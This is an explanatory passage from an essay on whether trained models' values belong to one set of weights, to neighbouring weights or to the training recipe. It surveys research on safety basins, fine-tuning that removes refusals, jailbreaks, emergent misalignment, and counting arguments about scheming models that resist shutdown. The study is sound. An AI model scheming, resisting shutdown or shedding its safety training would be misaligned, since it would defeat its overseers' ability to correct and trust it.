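$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

Lowering the temperature *T* sharpens the distribution over networks, just as lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the distribution over tokens. *T* = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and at *T* = 0 only the MAP estimates remain. Using a "cold" posterior, with *T* below 1, is like counting every training example 1/*T* times, with a matching change to the prior.

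If the prior and likelihood are right, *T* = 1 should give the best predictions. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on classifying small photos and on judging whether film reviews were positive. At *T* = 1, the posterior average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Lowering *T* below 0.1 improved the results for photos considerably, and the best temperatures for reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2. When they generated data from networks drawn from the prior, so that the prior and likelihood were right, *T* = 1 was best.

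Izmailov and colleagues, who sampled more accurately, found little sign of this effect. They attributed most of it to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, used none and still found a strong effect with some methods of approximating the posterior. The effect was much weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart, and switching between four simple priors made little difference. It seems to have several causes, including crude approximations. It also appears outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned to play simple games did better with colder posteriors.

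If we attribute values to the posterior, the choice of temperature matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two candidate networks, and the coin-seeker has a posterior probability of 75% at *T* = 1, which is odds of 3 to 1. At *T* = 0.1, the odds are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, even though the networks and the data are the same. Insisting on a "proper" posterior wouldn't help, because *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that raising only the likelihood to a power gives an ordinary posterior for a different choice of prior and likelihood. So a training recipe doesn't determine a single posterior to which we could attribute its values.

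### When a worse solution is more probable

In the corridor example, the two goals had equal shares of the posterior by assumption. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory estimates how the posterior divides between different solutions in singular models, such as neural networks.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep its loss low. For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the weights with a loss below some small ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area. If the loss is just *w*₁², the second weight doesn't affect it, and the disc becomes a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε then divides the area by only √2. In general, halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A solution with a low λ needs less precise weights and counts as simpler.

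With *n* training examples, the posterior gives little probability to weights whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the local minimum. The volume that remains is roughly proportional to *n*^(−λ), and the fit to the data contributes a factor of *e*^(−*nL*), where *L* is the loss at the minimum. Multiplying these and taking minus the logarithm gives the "free energy" of a solution:

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

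Solutions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how training could go wrong even when the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. An aligned solution could have the lowest loss and still have less posterior probability than a simpler, misaligned one.

Suppose the misaligned solution has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, and the aligned solution has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50. The log-odds in favour of the misaligned solution are then 40 log *n* − 0.001*n*, where log is the natural logarithm.

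| Training examples | From simplicity | From loss | Log-odds for misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 276 | −1 | 275 |
| 100,000 | 461 | −100 | about 360 |
| 527,000 | 527 | −527 | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 553 | −1,000 | −447 |

The misaligned solution is more probable until *n* reaches about 527,000, but a MAP estimate could be aligned before then. At 100,000 examples, the best aligned weights make the data *e*^100 times as likely as the best misaligned weights do, so the MAP estimate is aligned if their prior densities are similar. A random draw from the posterior would almost certainly be misaligned, because far more misaligned weight vectors than aligned ones are nearly as good as the best of their kind. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) makes the general point that the chance of drawing weights from a particular minimum depends on the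 total posterior probability around it, not just on how low the loss gets.

Changing the temperature can also reverse the result. At *T* = 0.1, 100,000 examples count roughly as much as a million, and the log-odds go from about 360 in favour of the misaligned solution to about 447 against it.

Log-odds of 360 correspond to odds of more than 10^156 to 1. If we drew networks from this posterior, we would never see an aligned one, so there is practically no spread between the two goals for a distributional view to rely on. The whole distribution is misaligned because practically every network in it is, and on the point view each of those networks would be misaligned too.

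An even split would be unusual. A 9 to 1 split, as in case C, corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2 or −2.2. In this example, the log-odds stay between those values for a range of only about 4,800 training examples, less than 1% of 527,000. The posterior also isn't easily split between two solutions with equal loss, because the odds between them are *n* to the power of the difference in λ. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 100,000 to 1.

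These figures are much more precise than the theory justifies. The formula holds in the limit of large *n* and omits terms that grow more slowly than log *n*, including a constant that depends on the prior. In a network with billions of weights, that constant could differ by hundreds between two solutions, which might cancel log-odds of 360. According to *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), researchers can calculate λ exactly only in special cases, such as networks without non-linear units, and otherwise have to estimate it by sampling. The usual guarantees that sampling methods will cover the whole posterior rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

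The theory also assumes that training examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, a model's own actions affect the data it learns from.

Most importantly, the formula describes a posterior, but developers train networks with gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two behaved alike. Small transformers first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training data, much as the posterior would shift with more examples. But in Wang and Murfet's bracket task, some training runs produced networks that check nesting and others produced networks that count. Adjusting the training data changed the proportions in the direction the theory predicted. However, if training drew exactly from the posterior, the two algorithms would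 need almost the same free energy to produce a mixture like this. Real training may therefore leave more spread between solutions than the posterior does, and the only way to measure how much is to retrain.

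## Do networks with nearly the same weights have the same values?

Developers usually change a model's weights after training it. They round the weights to fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, and they fine-tune it to add a skill or fix a fault. Other people do the same to models with public weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse someone else's fine-tuned model without repeating the original safety training. If "this model accepts shutdown" were true of only one exact set of weights, it might be true of the model the developer tested but not of the one people use.

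If values belong to a distribution of models, perhaps that distribution includes only the models with weights close to those of one trained model, rather than every model the training recipe could have produced.

### What counts as near

Distance in weight space, the most obvious measure, depends on which weights are used to represent a function. The tiny network from the second section outputs 3·max(0, *x*) − 2·max(0, *x* − 1). We can multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, from 3 to 0.03, without changing the function. If we then add 0.01 to that outgoing weight in each version, the original network's output at *x* = 2 goes from 4 to 4.02, while the rescaled network's goes from 4 to 6. So weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on two networks that compute the same function.

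We could measure nearness by loss instead, but the bracket-matching networks in the last section had the same training score while using different algorithms. A third measure is the number of fine-tuning steps between two models. This is closest to what developers do, although a few steps on the wrong data can change a model's behaviour a lot. Experiments on neighbouring models vary in which of these measures they use, which is partly why their results differ.

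### Specialists around a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, treat the result of pretraining as a distribution over weight vectors. They add independent random noise to every weight, usually with a standard deviation σ of 0.001, and test the resulting model on a task. For a model with 7 billion weights, this is a move of about 84 in weight space (0.001 × √7,000,000,000), even though each weight barely changes. Their "solution density" is the probability that the noise ε improves the model's score *s* by at least a margin *m*:

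$$\delta(m)=\mathbb{P}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

where θ is the original weight vector. They measured this for the Qwen2.5 family of open models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The density rose steadily with size. Small models tended to be at a peak, where nearly every change made them worse, and large models had many better ones around them.

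Gan and Isola also tested 500 perturbed models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the models on each task and calculated a score of 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. The score rose with model size, and they conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, which get better at one task and worse at others. However, a score of 1 only means that a model's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another, which could also happen by chance. If improving at one task regularly meant getting worse at the rest, the correlations would be negative and the score would be above 1.

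The specialists are still useful. Gan and Isola sampled up to 5,000 perturbed models, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and had them vote on each answer. The method raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 79.8% to 87.1%, and it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. In a separate breakdown with a strict answer checker, the voters got 86.7% right. Of this, 12.3 percentage points came from problems the original model had got wrong, and 19.0 points from problems it had solved but answered in the wrong format.

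Gan and Isola suggest that we can think of pretrained weights as specifying a distribution over models. But the weights determine only the centre of this distribution. They chose its width, σ, themselves, and a different σ would give a different distribution around the same weights.

### Similar gains from frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and then got similar ones without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. For each version of the model, Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each token's logit, using the same numbers for every question. One version might slightly prefer "so" to "therefore" throughout. As before, they made many versions, kept the best 50 and combined their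 answers by vote.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. The last column gives the accuracy of a vote among 50 ordinary samples from the original model.

| Task | Original model | Perturbed weights | Biased logits | Ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
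| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The perturbed weights had an advantage because the researchers tried 5,000 of them and only 1,000 sets of biases. When they tried the same number of each, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. Most of the gain for strong models seems to come from voting among varied answers. For weaker models, selecting good voters first also helps.

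Dufour and colleagues also explain that the two methods behave alike because a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the logits. At the usual noise level, a linear approximation of that shift reproduced 89.7% of the cases where perturbed weights changed the most probable token.

The geometric picture is still partly right, because neighbouring models do behave differently. Biasing the logits doesn't disprove this, since it is itself a small change to the network. (If the architecture had an adjustable bias for each output token, the biased model would be another nearby weight vector.) But the gains no longer show that the neighbours have different skills, because their differences could be as shallow as a preference for certain words. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out deeper differences. The language models they tested had at most 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola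 found the highest density at 32 billion.

Both papers are about skill at tasks. Gan and Isola mention that there might be "thickets of personalities", but didn't look for them. A shallow shift could still matter for values if a decision depends on one token. Suppose a model answers a shutdown request with "yes" or "no", and a perturbation raises the logit of "no" by 1, which divides the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. This would lower a 0.9 probability of "yes" to 0.77, but a 0.9999 probability only to 0.9997. Small perturbations would therefore mostly affect decisions that were already close.

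### Averaging over the neighbours

Random noise ignores whether the new weights still fit the training data. A local posterior favours the neighbours that do. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start from the trained weights *w*\* and choose a prior in the shape of a bell curve centred on them, which makes distant weights improbable. They then multiply this by the likelihood, as for any posterior:

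$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}$$

Here *L*ₙ is the average loss on *n* training examples, β sets how much the loss counts, and γ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near *w*\*. To sample from this distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\nabla L_n(w)-\gamma(w-w^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\eta$$

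The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards *w*\*. The last term adds fresh random noise η, and ε is the step size. In practice, the program estimates the gradient ∇*L*ₙ from a small batch of data. The noise keeps the weights from settling at one point, and the points they pass through form the sample.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, of which only the first affects the loss. If *nβL*ₙ is 49.5 times the square of the first weight's distance from its trained value, and γ is 1, then the first weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. The sample spreads out in the directions that the training data leave free, which shows how precisely the data fix each part of the network. (The local learning coefficient from the last section puts a single number on this.)

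Averages over the sample can also indicate how a model would respond to different training data. Baker and colleagues choose some quantity φ that depends on the weights, and imagine replacing a small fraction *h* of the training data with data from a new source. The "susceptibility" is the rate at which the average of φ would change:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\varphi\rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,\Delta L)$$

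where Δ*L* is a model's loss on the new data minus its loss on the old data. The covariance makes this practical, because researchers can calculate it from the sample they already have. They only need to check whether the neighbours with a high φ are also the ones that do relatively well on the new data.

Suppose φ is the rate at which a model accepts shutdown, and the sample consists of two equally probable neighbours with rates of 95% and 85%. Δ*L* is −0.1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The covariance of φ and Δ*L* is −0.005, so χ is 0.005. If *nβ* is 100 and the new source makes up 1% of the data, the average acceptance rate should rise by about 0.005 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.005, from 90% to 90.5%.

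Baker and colleagues didn't measure anything like this. Their φ was the change in loss when only one attention head's weights vary, and their model had just 3 million weights. The pattern of susceptibilities was enough to separate the heads that continue repeated sequences from the others, and this grouping agreed with earlier work that used other methods.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction of this kind by retraining. Its transformer, with 15 million weights, learned to generate random grids in which a path of filled squares connects the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make such paths easier to learn about, and models trained on more of the sparse grids did learn about them faster. So neighbouring networks can supply information about a checkpoint (a saved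 copy of a model) that its own outputs don't reveal directly.

Sampling nearby networks is harder with large models. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling methods on artificial networks for which they knew the right answer, with up to about 100 million weights. A version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight did best. At a billion weights, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampled networks weren't really neighbours of the original. When they held the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, the sample reflected only the prior. It was random noise around the trained weights, with no visible influence from the data.

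Ji and colleagues instead varied one component of the model at a time and stayed within a region where the predictions hardly changed. They studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B at 154 training checkpoints. For each of 144 components, they measured how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the component's weights, and how much the predictions change when its output is removed. Changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51, although much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. Other researchers have applied such methods to models with up to 9 billion weights, but without an independently identified mechanism to check the results against.

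This solution would be awkward for studying values, because if researchers keep only the neighbours that give the same answers to a set of prompts, they can't use those prompts to find differences between the neighbours. The neighbours could still answer other prompts differently, which would show that the answers to the first set don't determine the rest.

### Refusals in nearby models

Refusing harmful requests is closer to a value than matching brackets is. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues moved four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in random directions through weight space. They scaled each move to the size of the weights in each layer, which removes part of the problem with rescaled networks. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and checked its answers for typical refusal phrases.

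All four models kept refusing at about the original rate up to some distance from their original weights, then abruptly stopped. Performance on knowledge questions, by contrast, was best at the original weights and declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region where a model keeps refusing its "safety basin". This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on one exact set of weights.

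But the same paper reports that after Llama 2 was fine-tuned on only ten harmful examples, the share of 520 harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. These results are compatible because random directions are almost never harmful. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, a random step moves a model along any particular direction by only about a hundred-thousandth of the step's length, while fine-tuning on harmful examples moves it straight towards harmful behaviour. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept the model inside the basin.

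Later work describes the basin as wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model's weights could move a long way along the direction of its safety training and the model would stay safe, but they could move only a short way in a harmful direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the basin's boundary is sharp, so one large update can take a model out of it when many small updates might not.

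Researchers who want a single number often use a model's average refusal rate over random changes to its weights, a score that Peng and colleagues introduced. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare ways of repairing a model's safety. Peng and colleagues say the score predicts how well a model will withstand harmful fine-tuning, but they compared only two models. Vicuna scored 73 and Llama 2 scored 85. After training on ten harmful examples, Vicuna failed to refuse 89% of requests and Llama 2 failed to refuse 85%. This difference is small, and both models had become thoroughly unsafe.

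However, slightly changing the weights made models much less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For Llama 2, this result is based on six prompts, only four of which worked on the original model. It is still plausible, because some attackers optimise a prompt against one set of weights, and that prompt may rely on details that neighbouring models lack. So all the models in a region can refuse a plain request even if a particular jailbreak works on only some of them.

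### Fine-tuned descendants

Most people who fine-tune a model have no harmful purpose, but they can still change behaviour they didn't mean to change. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that training a model on programming examples made it better at Python but also increased its bias towards stereotypes. Fine-tuning for one purpose made an unrelated behaviour worse in three of the paper's four settings and better in the fourth.

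Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied many more descendants in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 121 fine-tuned variants of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B, which other people had made for purposes such as medicine, translation and programming. They sent each variant 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers compared each variant's average score with the original model's.

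In many categories the variants became riskier on average. For Qwen, the average shift was relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. On requests to infringe copyright, the variants of both models became safer on average. But in many categories the standard deviation of the shifts was larger than their mean. If the shifts followed a bell curve, at least 16% of the variants in those categories would have moved in the opposite direction to the average. Someone who knew only the average for "fine-tuned Qwen3-14B" would often be wrong about a particular variant.

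The variants aren't a random sample of what people do with these models. They include research models deliberately altered, for example by training them on insecure code or poisoned data, and 17 of the Qwen variants are checkpoints from one group's training runs. The spread among ordinary products could be smaller. The variants also differ in training data, so we can't infer from their spread how much two fine-tuning runs would differ if only the seed changed.

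For now, researchers have to test a descendant to find out what it does. They could avoid a lot of that testing if they could infer the shift from the change in the weights. Yoshida and colleagues trained an add-on that uses the effect of this change inside the network to make a model describe how its own safety has shifted. For models and categories not seen in training, the add-on identified the direction of the shift (safer, riskier or unchanged) 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma, compared with 48% and 51% for always giving the most common answer from the training set.

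### Do the neighbours define the values?

If a model's values belonged to the distribution of models around it, the two versions of the tiny network would count as different even though they always give the same output, because the same noise affects one much more than the other. The same could happen with two language models that answer every prompt identically. Unlike the redundancies that the point view had to allow for, this would be a difference in values with no possible difference in behaviour. We would also have to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and nothing about a model like Llama 2 determines the right size. If we took small random steps around Llama 2, practically every neighbour would refuse harmful requests, but if we took large enough ones, many would comply.

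It therefore makes more sense to treat neighbours as a test of how robust a model's values are. A person who would become cruel after a particular brain injury isn't cruel now. Similarly, a model that would resist shutdown after ten steps of fine-tuning may still accept it today, but the fragility of that acceptance is an important fact about the model.

The best objection is that "the model" often refers to something that lasts longer than one file. A company may update a product every few weeks under the same name, and the first section described values as lasting tendencies. If a product stopped accepting shutdown after its next update, it would be odd to call accepting shutdown one of its values. But this is a claim about the series of models that the company will release, each of which either accepts shutdown or doesn't. That series has little to do with random perturbations of one model's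 weights.

What the developer should test depends on what will happen to the weights. Rounding changes them in a roughly random way, so the safety basin offers some reassurance, and the rounded model is easy to test. Fine-tuning moves them in a direction that depends on the data, which a developer who publishes the weights can't control. The variance formula in the first section left out a term for nearby models, on the assumption that they all behave alike. That assumption is reasonable for small random changes and plain requests, but not for fine-tuning on ten well-chosen harmful examples.

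## Does the same training produce the same values each time?

The first term of the variance formula covers differences between training runs. Measuring it requires running one recipe several times, changing only the training seed, and comparing the models.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers studied whether repeated training gives the same ordinary performance before they studied anything like values. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training recipe "underspecified" if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. They trained several systems repeatedly with different random seeds, then gave the resulting models "stress tests" of behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

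Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed got about 76% of ordinary photos right, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, their average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread suggests that the training photos didn't determine how to classify pixelated ones, so the results depended on the seed. If every classifier had got worse by the same amount, we could have blamed a consistent flaw in the training method.

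Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to values. They pretrained BERT, an older language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with people's ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. A model's agreement with people's similarity ratings barely predicted how much it relied on gender. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that the result of such a stress test describes an individual checkpoint rather than a training method.

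In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues made the same distinction between a model "artifact" and the "procedure" that created it, and released 25 pretraining runs of BERT so that others could study the procedure. They proposed calculating error bars for the procedure by repeatedly drawing random samples from both the runs and the test questions, and recording how much the average result changes. The usual method resamples only the questions, which is enough for a claim about one artifact but can be misleading about the procedure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

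Two training runs with the same average score may fail on different cases. Among the 50 models in *PolyPythias*, those of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two outliers whose training loss had suddenly jumped. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

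Suppose two models each accept shutdown in 90% of contexts, and their answers have the same κ of 0.5. They would agree in 82% of contexts by chance, so this κ means that they agree in 91%. Both refuse in 5.5% of contexts, and each refuses alone in another 4.5%. A list of one model's refusals would therefore miss nearly half of the other's, even though the first term of the variance formula would be zero.

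### Refusals, biases and political views

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned two small open models on each of two general instruction datasets, using five seeds per combination, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

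This comparison used a sampling temperature of 0.7, so some of the nine-point gap comes from randomness in sampling the answers. If every answer were an independent draw with a 78% chance of fulfilling the request, the scores of five identical models would typically span about 5 percentage points. The gap is also the widest of about twenty (four combinations at five stages of training), so on its own it is weak evidence that the seed affects the score. However, scores also varied at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness.

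In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the seed, the fine-tuning data and pretraining. They studied 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a decision. They measured anchoring by asking a model what share of a resource to allocate, both with and without first asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1.

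They first fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their usual instruction data with three seeds each. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were consistent, while others were near zero under one seed and much stronger under another. Averaging over the seeds gave scores that correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models, which Itzhak and colleagues call strong, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. (They also used a cheaper method of fine-tuning, so the seed isn't the only possible reason for the mismatch.)

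The researchers then swapped the instruction data between models. The models' biases were more like those of models with the same pretraining than those of models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instruction data. On a clustering score where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03 and at random 0.01. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

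A score of 0.10 still means that the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and data, and each comes from a single pretraining run, so the biases might come from the pretraining recipe or from random choices in that run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals across 150 models. It found that which requests a model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data, although how often it refuses depends strongly on the data. A second pretraining run on the same data could therefore change which requests the model refuses while leaving its refusal rate about the same.

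Broad political tendencies may be more repeatable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five fine-tuning procedures on three pretrained models, with three seeds each. When the training data favoured one party, the models amplified the imbalance under all three seeds. The results varied least with direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning may add more randomness, because the model learns from answers it samples during training, and different seeds lead to different answers and rewards.

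The rewards can also depend on a seed. Developers often train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the main model to get high scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data. All ten shared one frozen language model and differed only in the part that turns its output into a score. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, which the paper treats as disagreement about preferences. However, reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, so two of them can have the same preferences even if one scores every answer three points higher. The share of answer pairs that the ten models rank differently would be a more informative measure.

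### Traits that appear in only some runs

Most of these differences are matters of degree, whereas in case C some models always accept shutdown and others never do. A split like that might appear in emergent misalignment, in which developers fine-tune a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They used two seeds and scored the models' answers to 240 prompts for alignment on a scale of 0 to 10. Insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned under both seeds and three under only one. The other seven did not become significantly more misaligned under either seed.

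The three split results look like case C, but a cut-off for statistical significance can make a difference of degree look like a difference of kind. For Llama-3.1-70B, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 2.06 points under one seed and by 0.99 under the other, and only the first drop counted as significant. The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B first showed significant misalignment after step 24 of 40 under one seed and after step 12 under the other. Stopping both runs at step 20 would have produced one apparently aligned model and one misaligned one, although the first run also led to misalignment later in training.

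Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, repeatedly fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice. They varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, rather than the random seed. They looked for a run that learned the advice just as well but stayed clearly better aligned, and found none. The largest apparent differences shrank as they tested the models on more samples. In this case, the data seem to have mattered much more than the path training took.

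An example from reinforcement learning looks more like case C. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models to play games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. In one game, two of eight runs with different seeds ended at the average reward that players get by always defecting, while players in the other six learned to earn more. The models in the two failed runs seem to have broken down rather than acquired a selfish goal. A mismatch between two calculations of the same probabilities had spoiled their training updates, and they often stopped following the required answer format.

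### Few runs and small models

These experiments would probably have missed a case like C. If one run in ten produced a model that never accepts shutdown, three runs would produce no such model 73% of the time. Most public reruns of pretraining also use models with a billion weights or fewer, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Studies of larger models usually repeat only the fine-tuning, so every copy starts from the same pretrained model. Developers have published almost no reruns of the full training of a leading model.

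Larger models might vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of *PolyPythias* models throughout training. Models with different seeds first became more alike, as they learned how common each word is, and then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models later slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

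This gives some reason to expect that two training runs of a leading model would agree more than these small ones. But the largest model compared had only 410 million weights, and the test used ordinary English text, on which the models agreed less about rare words than common ones. A request to shut down is also unusual, so agreement on everyday text may not carry over to it.

### Counting the ways to scheme

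Some arguments about AI risk concern the range of models that training could produce rather than one particular model. A well-known example is about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) observes in *Scheming AIs* that a model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training without scheming, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help with nearly all of them.

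According to the strict version of this "counting argument", training will probably produce a schemer because there are more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, according to which we should give scheming substantial probability unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. Both versions assume that advanced models will have goals and understand their situation, and that a schemer would do about as well in training as any other model.

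Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Nearly every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers almost everywhere else, yet trained networks do generalise. They do so even though they can represent the bad functions, as researchers have shown by deliberately training networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else.

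Counting possibilities is misleading when they aren't equally probable. Suppose there are a thousand possible scheming goals and only one harmless goal. If each scheming goal resulted from one training run in 100,000, only 1% of runs would produce a schemer.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a related point with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability of a "random" goal similarly depends on how training selects goals.

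Some commenters on both essays defend a modified argument that counts weight vectors rather than functions or goals. Simple functions correspond to far more weight vectors, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise (Mingard and colleagues found evidence that training favours functions roughly according to how many weight vectors produce them). The count could still favour scheming if "have some goal or other, and behave well for now" takes less information to specify than one particular harmless goal. But the argument then depends mostly on assumptions about which networks training favours, and it is unclear what counting adds.

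A better reply is that more training data can correct a bad generalisation but might not correct a schemer. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of seeking the coin, and researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes. A capable schemer would fetch the coin wherever they put it, so the training would not change its goal. But this reply applies only once a model can scheme. Scheming also takes extra computation, so training might reach a model that doesn't scheme first.

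The addition example refutes the strict argument, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is 0.1% or less. For that they need an account of what training favours. They suggest, for example, that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reason to lower the probability, but it is hard to derive a figure from it.

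Belrose and Pope also deny that a model has an inner goal separate from its behaviour, so for them there is no set of goals to count. Their view resembles interpretationism. Even if they are right, a model could accept shutdown whenever people are watching and resist when it could succeed, and we would still want to know how often training produces that pattern.

### From the recipe to one model

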